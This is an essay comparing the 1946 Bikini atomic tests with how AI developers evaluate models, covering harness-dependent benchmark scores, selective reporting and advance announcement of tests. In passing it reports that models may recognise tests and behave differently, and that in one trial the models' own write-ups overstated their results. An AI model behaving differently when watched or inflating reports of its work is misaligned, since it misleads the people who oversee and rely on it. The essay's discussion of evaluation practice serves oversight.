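# Operation Crossroads and AI Testing: Are Announced, Press-Observed Tests a Model for AI Developers?

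## The 1946 Bikini tests and how AI models are tested now

Operation Crossroads was a pair of atomic bomb tests that the United States carried out in July 1946 at Bikini Atoll, a ring of coral islands in the central Pacific. A joint Army and Navy task force exploded one bomb in the air above a fleet of empty warships and another in the water beneath it, to find out how the new weapon would affect a navy. The government announced the tests more than six months ahead and brought reporters, members of Congress and foreign officials to watch, which made these the first nuclear explosions with an invited audience. President Harry Truman also named a civilian panel to review the tests.

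The companies that build the most capable AI models also run trials of what their systems can do, including trials of dangerous abilities, and they run most of them in private. Whether they should do something closer to what the task force did at Bikini depends partly on what kind of event Crossroads was. Here, a test is a trial designed to tell the people running it something they do not know, and a demonstration is a trial designed to convince an audience of something. Crossroads was both. The answer also depends on whether the trial takes place before or after anyone has used the technology, which is easy to misremember in the case of Bikini.

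### Trinity, the Franck Report and Crossroads

Before dawn on 16 July 1945, scientists from the Los Alamos laboratory secretly set off the first atomic explosion, in a test called Trinity. The plutonium device sat on top of a 100-foot steel tower in the New Mexico desert. Los Alamos had designed two kinds of bomb, as Grant (2020) explains in *The Trinity test*. One fired a piece of uranium at another, and its designers were so confident in it that they never tested it at full scale before it destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. The other used a surrounding layer of explosives to crush a plutonium core. The physics of this design was much less familiar, so the designers wanted to see it work before using it in the war. The Trinity device exploded with a force equal to 21,000 tons of TNT, more than they had predicted. Twenty-four days later, an American bomber dropped a weapon of the same type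 on Nagasaki.

People saw the flash of the Trinity test from as far as 160 miles away. As a cover story, the Army issued a press release saying that an ammunition magazine had exploded without hurting anyone. Officials did not disclose the real cause until after the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Trinity*.

A month before Trinity, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago recommended that the United States demonstrate the bomb before using it in war. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a secret memorandum of 11 June, proposed showing it to representatives of the United Nations (then the states allied against Germany and Japan) "on the desert or a barren island". The scientists believed that only an international agreement, which would require trust, could prevent a nuclear arms race. They doubted that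 anyone would trust a country that had built an indiscriminate weapon in secret, used it on a city without warning and then asked the world to join in abolishing it. After the demonstration, the United States could still use the bomb against Japan if those nations and the American public approved, perhaps following an ultimatum.

Franck and his colleagues favored a demonstration only if an international agreement was within reach. Otherwise, they thought the United States would do better to put off any demonstration for as long as it could. They wrote that the arms race would begin in earnest by the morning after the first demonstration, and that other nations would be more reluctant to join it if they had to guess whether the bomb worked. The best-known plea for a public demonstration therefore includes an argument against one, which applies whenever the audience includes competitors and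 no treaty is in prospect.

The government's scientific advisers rejected the proposal within the week. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied on 16 June that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". The Interim Committee, the group of senior officials whom they advised, had already discussed a demonstration on 31 May, when Ernest Lawrence raised the idea. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, the members feared that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. The fears about the plane and the prisoners applied to a demonstration over enemy territory but not to one for allied observers in New Mexico, where a dud or the loss of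 surprise would still have been a concern. On 21 June the committee sided with its scientists, and the demonstration never took place.

Crossroads resembled the Franck proposal in its remote island, its foreign observers, and the hope some people had for an agreement on international control. But it took place almost a year after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when the bomb was already in the American arsenal. The Crossroads weapons were nearly identical to the one dropped on Nagasaki and reportedly came from a stockpile of nine, according to Delgado's *Operation Crossroads*, a chapter of the National Park Service's study of the wrecks. The tests could not have informed the decision to use the bomb for the first time, so they are not a precedent for testing a technology in public before deploying it.

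In 1946 the armed forces still lacked good measurements of the atomic bomb's effects. *Operation Crossroads*, a pictorial record published that year by Joint Task Force One's historians, describes the instruments at Trinity as meagre and the data from the two Japanese cities as rough estimates. Nobody had exploded an atomic bomb near a ship. The tests did a good deal to fill this gap in knowledge, but it concerned the effects of a weapon already in service.

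### From the announcement to Baker

Proposals for a naval test of the atomic bomb began almost as soon as the war ended. On 16 August 1945 Lewis Strauss, an adviser to the Secretary of the Navy, recommended a test to show that ships could survive the bomb. Nine days later Senator Brien McMahon called in the Senate for an atomic attack on captured Japanese ships to show how effective the bomb was against them. The Army Air Forces asked for some of those ships in September. On 16 October Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, agreed to a joint operation under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with a few modern American ships among the targets. The government officially announced the operation on 10 December.

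According to the National WWII Museum's *Operation Crossroads*, the Joint Chiefs decided to publicise the tests and admit both foreign and American press before they created a task force to run them. Truman approved the plan on 10 January 1946. Joint Task Force One was formed the next day under Vice Admiral William Blandy, and at its first press conference, on 24 January, it announced which 35 major ships would serve as targets.

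Bikini suited the planners because it was remote, under American control and within a bomber's range of the airfield at Kwajalein, and because its lagoon could shelter a large fleet. *Bikini Overture*, a chapter of the 1947 official report, gives the number of residents as 162; other counts run as high as 167. In February the American military governor of the Marshall Islands asked them to leave, and on 7 March the Navy took them to Rongerik, an atoll about 125 miles east. The islanders understood the move to be temporary.

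The operation involved roughly 42,000 people, most of them Navy personnel, along with 242 ships and 156 aircraft. Surveyors made new charts of the lagoon because the only existing ones were Japanese and poor, and engineers used more than 100 tons of dynamite to clear coral from the anchorages. Counts of the target ships range from 93 to 96. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operation Crossroads* gives 95, as does Delgado, who lists two aircraft carriers, five battleships, four cruisers, twelve destroyers, eight submarines and nineteen attack transports, with landing craft and barges making up most of the rest. Many were old American ships that the Navy no longer needed. Three were war prizes: the Japanese battleship *Nagato*, the Japanese cruiser *Sakawa* and the German cruiser *Prinz Eugen*.

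Blandy anchored more than 20 ships within 1,000 yards of the battleship *Nevada*, the aiming point for the first bomb. Joint Task Force One noted that a normal anchorage would hold three large warships in that area. The other ships were anchored at increasing distances. This layout was meant to produce every grade of damage, from total to slight, so that engineers could work out how damage fell off with distance. The ships carried measured amounts of fuel and ammunition, live animals in place of crews, and many of the more than 10,000 instruments that the task force spread over ships, islands and aircraft. Unmanned, radio-controlled planes were to fly through the cloud and collect samples.

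Time magazine reported early in 1946 that 3,500 press, radio and newsreel people had asked to attend, and that the Navy would have room for no more than 150 on its press ship, the *Appalachian*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would have preferred to confine the reporters to the ship, let them describe what they could see and send them home. The Navy wanted the story of the decade, and Time judged that it had won by the time the correspondents' train left Washington. Delgado counts 114 press representatives at Bikini, 75 of whom stayed for the second explosion. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Operation Crossroads* (1946) instead gives 118 on the press ship alone and some 30 more at Kwajalein, with about half as many correspondents for the second test.

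Other guests travelled on separate ships. The government invited two observers from each of the eleven other countries on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, including the Soviet Union. Truman had postponed the first test from 15 May to 1 July. The National WWII Museum says he did this so that members of Congress could attend, while the National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents, points to a clash with the United Nations talks on controlling atomic energy. Both reasons may well have contributed. Four senators and nine representatives watched the first explosion, and one senator and five representatives watched the second. Congress had formally authorised the tests on 14 June, only 17 days before the first explosion, and had capped the number of American combat ships in the target fleet at 33.

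After a full rehearsal on 24 June and a favourable weather forecast on 30 June, the task force evacuated the lagoon, and its support ships withdrew at least ten nautical miles. At 9 a.m. on 1 July, a B-29 dropped the bomb for test Able. It burst about 520 feet above the water and roughly 2,000 feet from its target, the *Nevada*. Two transports sank almost at once, two destroyers within hours and the *Sakawa* the next day. Navy histories agree on these five ships, but the Department of Energy's *Operation Crossroads* reports only three sunk. Many more ships were badly damaged, but little radioactivity lingered, and crews were back aboard nearly all the surviving ships within a day, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's fact sheet *Operation Crossroads*.

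For the Baker test on 25 July, the task force hung an identical bomb 90 feet below a landing ship anchored among the targets, in water about 180 feet deep. The explosion threw up a column of water more than a mile high and left almost no trace of the landing ship. By Delgado's count, nine other vessels sank, including the carrier *Saratoga*, the battleship *Arkansas* and the *Nagato*. The Navy reported eight at the time, and later archaeological work suggested twelve. The falling water drenched most of the surviving fleet in radioactive spray, and on 10 August Blandy stopped the clean-up at Bikini. The Joint Chiefs then shelved Charlie, a third test planned for deep water, and dissolved the task force on 1 November.

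### How a leading AI model is tested

Testing of an AI model starts during training and continues after its public release, so there is no single test day. Practices vary by company, but the leading developers in late 2026 follow much the same broad sequence.

Testing starts inside the company with capability evaluations, which are structured trials of what a model can do, including dangerous things. To test hacking, for example, the testers build an isolated copy of a computer network with known weaknesses, tell the model to retrieve a particular file, limit its time or steps, and record whether it succeeds. They repeat this with many tasks of varying difficulty, then compare the results with the performance of human specialists or with a threshold the company has set. Where the real task would be too dangerous, as with biological weapons, they use substitutes such as expert-written questions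 or harmless laboratory procedures. Other evaluations examine how the model behaves, such as whether it deceives its users or tampers with the systems that monitor it.

A low score may understate what a model can do, because results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and training that testers use to bring out its full ability. A model that fails a task on one attempt with no tools may succeed on the tenth attempt with a programming environment, in which case the set-up caused the original failure. Good conduct in a test can also be misleading, because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently from how it would at work.

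Many developers then let third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the company, test the model or review the developer's own tests. METR, an American non-profit, is a well-known example. Government bodies do similar work, notably the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, which have both examined models before release by agreement with the companies. How much an outside body can find out depends on its access level, meaning how much of the model and its documentation it may use. With the least access, it can send the model questions and read the answers, as any customer could. With more, it might get a version without the usual safeguards, the model's hidden reasoning, or its internal workings. What it can find out also depends on how long it has, and a few days is a short time to examine a new model.

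When the company releases the model, it normally publishes a system card, which reports the test results and the safeguards in place. Some cards run past a hundred pages and include findings from outside evaluators. The card is how most people first learn that a given test took place. Developers do not usually announce the date of a dangerous-capability evaluation, and they do not invite reporters to observe it.

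A developer can release a model in stages, for example by starting with a small group of customers or limiting some abilities to users it has vetted. It may also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy, and the developer cannot recall it.

Before a new model goes on sale, the developer's own engineers and researchers often use it to write software and run experiments, out of public view. This internal deployment makes the term "pre-deployment test" confusing. The term means an evaluation before public release, but by then the model may already have been in use inside the company for weeks or months. Such a test therefore often differs from Trinity, which took place before any use of the plutonium bomb. Crossroads was comparable to testing a product that had been on the market for most of a year.

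## Tests that inform and demonstrations that persuade

A test can both inform the people who run it and persuade the people who watch it, but the two aims call for different designs. Someone who wants information chooses conditions in which the outcome is uncertain, varies them, and protects the instruments, while someone who wants to persuade chooses conditions likely to give the desired result in a form everyone can see. The organisers of Crossroads also had to deal with two armed services that wanted to persuade the public of opposite things.

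### The bargaining over the target fleet

Lewis Strauss and Senator McMahon each wanted a test to demonstrate a conclusion he had already reached. Strauss wanted to protect the Navy's budget. He warned in August 1945 that without a test there would be "loose talk to the effect that the fleet is obsolete", and Congress would be less willing to pay for a large postwar Navy. He suggested scattering many target ships widely, which meant most were bound to survive. McMahon expected the opposite result, and wanted his proposed attack on the Japanese ships to "prove to us just how effective the atomic bomb is".

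Both services remembered 1921, when bombers under General Billy Mitchell sank every target ship the Navy provided for a trial of air power. Truman brought this up at a White House meeting in February 1946, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. He said Mitchell had rigged the trial, and he read from a letter in which his Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, suspected the military of planning something similar. Truman trusted his commanders to be objective, but he told them the public had to be convinced of it too. Howard Peterson, the Assistant Secretary of War, thought the public would treat the test as a contest and decide that the Navy had "won" if the fleet held up better than people expected.

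The first argument was about spacing. Under pressure from the Army, Blandy put more ships close to the aiming point than the Navy wanted. Blast weakens quickly with distance, so the number of ships near the explosion largely determined how many could sink. All five ships that sank in Able were within 760 yards of the burst, and eleven of the fourteen others that suffered serious damage were within 1,000 yards. If Blandy had copied a normal anchorage, with two or three large ships in a circle of that size, the same explosion could hardly have sunk more than two or three. If the bomb had burst over the *Nevada* as planned, it would probably have sunk at least nine. A newspaper reader who saw only the number of sinkings could not have told how much of the result was due to the power of the bomb and how much to the layout of the fleet and the accuracy of the bombardier.

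Blandy was open about the layout. "It is our intention to inflict damage deliberately," he told a press conference on 26 March, and his planners explained several times that the fleet did not resemble one at sea or in port. According to the National Security Archive, he told the civilian review panel that month that the ships were clustered tightly because blast pressure fell off rapidly with distance, and so that a badly aimed bomb would still burst near at least one large ship. Both reasons would have persuaded engineers who wanted measurements and airmen who wanted sinkings.

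The services also disagreed about what the ships should carry. General Curtis LeMay of the Army Air Forces demanded that every ship have a full load of oil, ammunition and fuel. Blandy refused and loaded only sample amounts, arguing that fires and internal explosions might sink ships that engineers could otherwise inspect afloat. His argument was sound, since a wreck under 180 feet of water is hard to examine, but it also favoured the Navy's case. LeMay's demand had some merit too, because a warship in service carries fuel and ammunition, and they are part of what makes it vulnerable. The carrier *Saratoga* was more than a mile from the Able burst, well beyond nearly all the other serious damage, but it had aircraft aboard with volatile fuel in their tanks, and a fire damaged it badly before crews put it out.

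The Army therefore got most of what it wanted on spacing, which raised the likely number of sinkings, and the Navy got its way on fuel, which lowered it. Each side could defend its preference as better science, so the design alone is not enough to establish anyone's motive. The exception is the placing of the *Nagato*, the battleship from which the attack on Pearl Harbor had been commanded. The planners put it near the aiming point to make sure that it would sink. They accepted a worse measurement for the sake of this symbolism, since the ship already had unrepaired war damage, which may have made the effects of the bomb harder to work out.

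The number of ships sunk also did not measure what would happen to crews. The target ships had nobody aboard to pump out water or fight fires, and nobody who could die of radiation. When scientists objected that the tests might show ships surviving while ignoring the effects on sailors, Blandy added animals to some of the ships. The Federation of American Scientists, which represented many people from Los Alamos, warned before the tests that the number of ships destroyed would be a poor measure of the bomb. The area of total destruction was only about one square mile, so perhaps one or two ships would sink, and readers might not realise what the same explosion would do to a city. The Federation also asked the Navy to announce the actual power of each explosion.

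After Able, naval officers emphasized that many ships were still afloat. Colonel Herbert Gee, an Army engineer who watched with the Manhattan Project's observers, wrote that Blandy and others stressed this so heavily that his group found it funny and concluded that the Navy was "grasping at straws". Gee's amusement should be discounted a little because he belonged to the rival service, but he had looked at the fleet through field glasses and seen severe damage to the superstructure of even the main capital ship.

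A trial intended mainly to inform would have been followed by a second one. In his original proposal of October 1945, Admiral King asked for one set of explosions to find the weaknesses in existing ships and a later set to see whether redesigned ships did better. The second set never took place. Naval architects got many measurements from the first, but they had no comparable trial in which to check the design changes they based on them.

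### Oppenheimer's case for smaller experiments

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, thought the Navy could learn what it needed more cheaply. At Blandy's March briefing he asked whether a trial with models could provide the same information. Admiral William Parsons and others replied that models could not duplicate the structure of real ships. This is a serious objection, because a warship's plates, pipes, joints and machinery do not all lose strength in proportion when scaled down.

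Oppenheimer wrote to Truman about his doubts shortly before he resigned from the panel. He repeated that models would give valuable information, and added that "simple laboratory methods" would too. He also warned that the bomb might fail. The type chosen for Bikini had a known design problem, and the Navy had turned down a recommendation to use an improved version. A dud would have taught the engineers very little about ships and would have happened in front of the foreign guests. His last objection was that the whole question was "trivial", because the overwhelming power of atomic weapons lay in their use against cities and centres of production.

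The bombs worked, so no one had to explain a failed test. The record is mixed on whether models and calculation could have replaced the tests. Before Baker, the British physicist William Penney estimated that the explosion would raise a column of water about 8,000 feet high, which would collapse over many ships and contaminate them. The actual column rose about 5,500 feet and did contaminate many ships as it collapsed, so Penney had identified the main danger without a test. But the intensity of the radioactivity still surprised the experts, who learned how bad it was only by setting off the bomb. That supports the Navy's case for testing.

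The full-scale explosions had weaknesses as experiments. During Able, the destroyer *Lamson* sank 760 yards from the burst while seven closer ships stayed afloat. The *Lamson* had been broadside to the blast, and the seven others had their sterns towards it. The ships' orientation, distance and type all varied at once, and the engineers could not turn the ships around and try again, as they could have with models. The Navy knew the value of testing with models, since it rehearsed Baker with dynamite and model ships on a pond outside Washington that it called Little Bikini.

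But Little Bikini would never have settled the quarrel between the services. Few members of Congress could check a blast-pressure calculation, and fewer voters would have believed one from the Navy. Using 95 real ships gave the government, among other things, a result that people outside the laboratory might accept. Oppenheimer's criticism is strongest if Crossroads was purely a test. It applies less to Crossroads as a demonstration, although his complaint that the question was trivial applies there too, since an audience that watched ships survive could easily draw the wrong conclusion about cities.

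### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

AI developers and evaluators now have arguments much like the one between Blandy and LeMay. One concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player receives no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan its moves. The foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public before using them on AI models, and people were able to solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished. To do well, a model therefore has to solve a level without too much trial and error.

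A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, carries out its moves and determines what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

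The choice of harness, the software around a model, has had a very large effect on scores. In spring 2026 the best models scored only 0.43% and 0.18% on these games, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Later models did far better, and better still with more help from the harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI raised one model's score almost fivefold by changing two settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness Nvidia wrote.

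| Model | Standard harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | every level cleared (Nvidia's harness) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% (Provider Adapter) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% (Provider Adapter) |

Memory affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. The model scored 96.7% when ARC Prize set its reasoning to "none" and used the Provider Adapter, but 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. It evidently had most of the ability it needed to play the games, but the standard harness made that ability hard to use. A tester who had only the lower score would have underestimated what customers could do with the model using features OpenAI already offered.

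Both scores are legitimate measurements. The standard harness lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies on equal terms, while the adapter lets it measure how well one model performs with the tools its maker recommends. ARC Prize published both scores, along with the cost of every run. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI told customers that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Press reports then compared this 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness. TNW also printed the comparison, and later corrected it. When both models used the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, an enormous improvement that the publicity exaggerated.

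By November the adapter score could no longer measure much improvement, because GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor had already come within a tenth of a percentage point of the maximum. In the standard harness the score rose from 62.7% to 70.3%, which was better evidence of whether the model had improved. The perfect adapter score was more striking, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, put it in the summary beneath the headline, along with a warning that the model had needed a special setup.

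A perfect score can also mislead people about what was measured. According to TNW, OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities, partly because of the September result. ARC Prize called the result a milestone but declined to call the model AGI. Unlike most work, the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that many early users disliked GPT-6.2 Astra. He found that it could solve extremely hard problems and still fail to grasp what the user wanted. His evidence is a collection of impressions, not a controlled trial, but the games were never meant to detect that kind of failure.

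The company and the foundation argued about the test conditions much as the Navy and the Army had. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said that the two had debated how best to test OpenAI's models. He eventually ruled out any harness that was built to beat this particular benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, even if other companies lack an equivalent, as long as the tester reports the setting and the cost. The Decoder read this as a concession that the earlier score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

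Blandy and LeMay had to agree on one load of fuel because each ship could go through the explosion only once. Chollet, by contrast, could have the same model play under both sets of conditions and publish the two scores side by side, which ARC Prize has decided to do from now on.

### An unseen training method and famous problems

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a trial designed much more clearly to inform. It tested whether two AI models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. The models had not seen the human method, and they had thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' own write-ups overstated their results.

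Several features make this a good test. Epoch AI did not know how the models would do, and either a high or a low result would have been informative. The models could not succeed by remembering the answer. The testers could compare the models' results with a human result instead of taking the write-ups at face value, which would have overstated how well the models did. The main weakness is that one training method is a small sample of AI research, and a model might have done much better or worse on another.

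The trial also shows how such a test becomes less informative over time. Epoch AI tried two newer models whose training data already covered the human method. They did better but did not fully solve the task, and it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from skill. Repeating the trial on new models requires another discovery that is not in their training data. Publishing the test in full makes that problem worse, because the publication may end up in the next model's training data.

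Companies have also turned to famous unsolved problems in mathematics. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra mentions, in the same sentence, the model's 98% score on a mathematics benchmark and its help in solving long-standing open problems. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, objected to this practice in September 2026. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and colleagues accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but complained that companies were harming mathematics by using such problems as a benchmark. Mathematicians value a solution largely for the understanding they gain while searching for it, and a company that wants only the solution may not pursue that understanding.

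These feats can be defended partly as tests and partly because a correct proof is worth having, even if the company wanted it for publicity. Mathematicians posed the problems long before the models existed, so no developer could have made them easy. Since nobody had solved them, a model cannot have memorised the answer. Most importantly, outsiders can check a proof without access to the model, knowledge of the harness, or trust in the company's account of the experiment. If the proof is in a formal language, a computer can check it. By that standard, a proof of a famous theorem is better evidence than almost any score in a launch announcement.

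A proof is much weaker evidence about the model's ordinary performance. The company decides which successes to announce, and the public seldom learns how many other problems the model failed to solve or how much help people gave it. A solved problem shows that the model, with that help, can do this at least once, but not how often. The medallists' objection has something in common with the Federation's complaint about counting sunken ships. In both cases, the people with the most technical knowledge thought the organisers had chosen a result because it was easy to recognise, and that the public would mistake it for what mattered.

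### How far the comparison holds

An obvious objection is that a bomb releases a fixed amount of energy, while a model's measured ability depends on how testers elicit it. Both Crossroads explosions had a yield of about 23 kilotons, and no later improvement in instruments or technique could make them stronger. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% or 38.3% depending on two settings, and someone may soon find a third that changes its score again.

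This difference is smaller than it looks. The main purpose of Crossroads was to measure damage to ships, which depended heavily on their spacing, fuel and orientation, and on where the bomb fell. The state of the fleet after the explosion is therefore a better counterpart to a benchmark score. A reader needs to know the test conditions to interpret either result.

After Crossroads, engineers could expect another bomb of the same design to do roughly the same damage to the same ship at the same distance. A released AI model is unlikely to stay at the level it reached in testing, because users will give it new tools and better harnesses, and may retrain it if they have its weights. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that retraining can remove a model's safeguards easily and cheaply. A single well-publicised trial would therefore be a poor basis for reassuring people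 about a model that others will keep improving.

AI tests are much easier to repeat than Crossroads was. Crossroads cost about $2.2 billion in 2016 dollars, according to the National Security Archive, and used two bombs from a very small stockpile. ARC Prize's runs with GPT-6 Astra each cost about $17,000 to $50,000. Evaluators can therefore vary one condition at a time, which the engineers at Bikini could not do, and other groups can repeat the work.

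But when tests are easy to repeat, it is also easier to get a flattering result. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean running an evaluation under different conditions until the score goes up. TNW reports that after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, *Fortune* compared archived copies of the announcement and found five changed figures. The model's rate of false statements was first 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offered a more innocent explanation, which is that the model version, settings and grading often change until the last hours before a launch. He proposed that companies say what they changed whenever they revise a published number. Whichever explanation is right, the Navy could describe the result of Able favourably, but it could not drop the bomb ten times and report the best result.

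The organisers also differ, since a government ran Crossroads and private companies run most tests of AI. Klyman and Piliero report that firms produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two. A company can choose an audience that will help it sell its product. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complained that enthusiasts had been given an early look at the model and sceptics had not, which he called sound marketing but often misleading. The Navy had its own interest in the outcome, because it had a budget to defend. The more important difference is that the president could impose outside reviewers on both services, whereas a company with no legal obligation to test in public decides for itself whether to do so.

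Many critics reject comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons altogether. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear technology's most important political use is in weapons. Nuclear programmes need scarce materials that governments can withhold, while software and knowledge are easy to copy. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas the strategic value of AI grows by degrees.

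These are good arguments against copying the nuclear non-proliferation system, but they bear less directly on whether outsiders should watch a test. The ease of copying software, for instance, makes it difficult to stop AI from spreading, but it doesn't stop a company from inviting an observer. The other two reasons do matter here. Crossroads had a fairly narrow subject, the effects of one type of bomb on ships and equipment, and its critics still thought the subject badly chosen. A general-purpose model can write software, give medical advice and help plan an attack on a computer network, and no single event could cover all of that. Gradual progress also makes it harder to choose a date. AI has no equivalent of the bomb's clear first explosion, and a test of today's model may be out of date after the next round of training or a change to the harness.

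Klyman and Piliero also think the differences outweigh the similarities, but they still suggest that governments consider requiring companies to assess risks rigorously in secure facilities before deploying advanced models. These assessments would provide information, as Crossroads did, but without most of the demonstration that served to persuade.

Hatz (2025) defends the comparison more broadly in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them by subject: the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. She accepts most of the differences that critics list, but replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, which scholars can adapt. Its failures are warnings, and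 its more ambitious proposals, such as international ownership of dangerous materials, make it easier to discuss bold ideas today. Scholars can also learn by finding out that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI, and why.

Her sample probably makes the analogy look somewhat better than it is. She included only works that explicitly used the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so scholars who thought the comparison worthless were unlikely to be included. She also repeats a warning from two of the works that history provides no counterfactuals and, in this case, only one example. We can't know how the 1946 tests would have turned out without reporters present.

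Even so, her argument fits the dispute over the target fleet fairly well. Blandy had one fleet and very few bombs, so he had to compromise and explain the compromise to the press. An AI developer that shows the public only its most favourable setup does not have that excuse, because it can usually run the less favourable one for a few tens of thousands of dollars.

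## What is gained and lost by announcing a test in advance

A developer that can rerun a test for a few tens of thousands of dollars can keep quiet about the runs that went badly. If it announces the test beforehand, outsiders know to ask for the result, and withholding it starts to look suspicious. How well this works depends on whether the developer announces only that a test will take place, or also the date, the method, and what would count as success or failure. Organisers often announce the date and method but not how they will judge the result.

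### How notice limits selective reporting

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of producing an impressive result on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. If the developer announces a single attempt and makes it in public, the chance of an impressive result is 10%. If the developer makes ten attempts in private, the chance that all ten disappoint is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The developer will therefore have at least one impressive result to publish about 65% of the time, and can describe that result without saying anything false.

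A reader learns very little from a success that a developer picked from several private attempts. If one model succeeds on 10% of its attempts and a much better one on 60%, the better model is six times as likely to succeed in a single announced attempt, so a success there is fairly good evidence of ability. After ten private attempts, the better model will almost certainly have a success to publish, but the weaker one has a 65% chance of having one too. The better model is then only about one and a half times as likely to have a success to publish.

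A public date addresses the problem of hidden attempts, but the developer can still choose which measurements to highlight. If it makes one attempt in public and measures five unrelated things, each with a 10% chance of looking impressive by luck, the chance that at least one will look impressive is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The developer can rule this out only by announcing in advance which measurement will count.

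Medical researchers guard against both problems with preregistration. Before a trial begins, they publicly register a dated plan that names the main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because treatments and trial designs may also have changed over those years.

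### The missing criterion at Bikini

The government announced Crossroads in December 1945 and set a date for the first explosion well ahead, though it later moved the date by six weeks. It also disclosed much of the method, including the names of the major target ships, the type of bomb and the reasons for the crowded anchorage. With so few bombs and so many reporters, the task force could hardly have repeated the test many times and published only the best result. But it had many measurements to choose from, and nobody had settled in advance which of them would show whether navies were obsolete.

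Each service chose its own standard for judging the results after the tests. Delgado reports in *The Significance of the Sunken Vessels of Operation Crossroads* that the airmen pointed out that only nine target vessels had escaped sinking, damage and unacceptable contamination, and took this as proof that ships were intolerably vulnerable. The Navy replied that the ships had been anchored close together with nobody aboard, and that modern ships would do much better if they spread out, manoeuvred and defended themselves. Hanson Baldwin of the New York Times, a Navy sympathiser, suggested that a crew might have saved the carrier *Saratoga* after Baker. This argument was weak, because the ship was too radioactive for salvage teams to board.

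Blandy had told reporters in March, before the tests, that the layout of the anchored ships did not resemble a real fleet. Announcing the method let anyone check that the Navy had not invented this point after seeing the results. But nobody had agreed how much to discount the damage for the crowding, so the Navy could blame the crowding for any number of sinkings. The airmen could explain a small number by pointing out that the ships carried so little fuel and ammunition.

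On 26 May, five weeks before Able, the Federation of American Scientists (1946) tried to tell the public how to interpret the result. Its statement, which drew on a report by scientists at Los Alamos, warned against counting sunken ships and advised readers to discount headlines such as "Fleet Survives Test" or "Only One Ship Sunk". The scientists expected the bomb to affect perhaps ten ships out of a hundred appreciably and to sink one or two. Hans Bethe, who had directed theoretical physics at Los Alamos, predicted that it would sink no capital ships (battleships or large carriers).

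The statement also compared costs. A battleship cost about $100 million and a destroyer $20 million, while Oppenheimer had estimated that a bomb could be made for about $1 million. An enemy could use several bombs on one ship and still spend less than the ship cost. But a square mile of an average American city was worth about $500 million, so the enemy would probably do better to bomb a city instead. By this measure, even a fleet that survived almost intact would give people on land no reason to feel safer.

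The forecasts were partly right. Able sank five ships, more than the Federation had expected, but Bethe was right that none would be a capital ship. The Federation thought well-shielded sailors below decks would probably be safe from radiation at fairly short distances. But it also warned that radioactive water and windblown particles could kill crews far from an explosion, which is close to what Baker would have done to a manned fleet.

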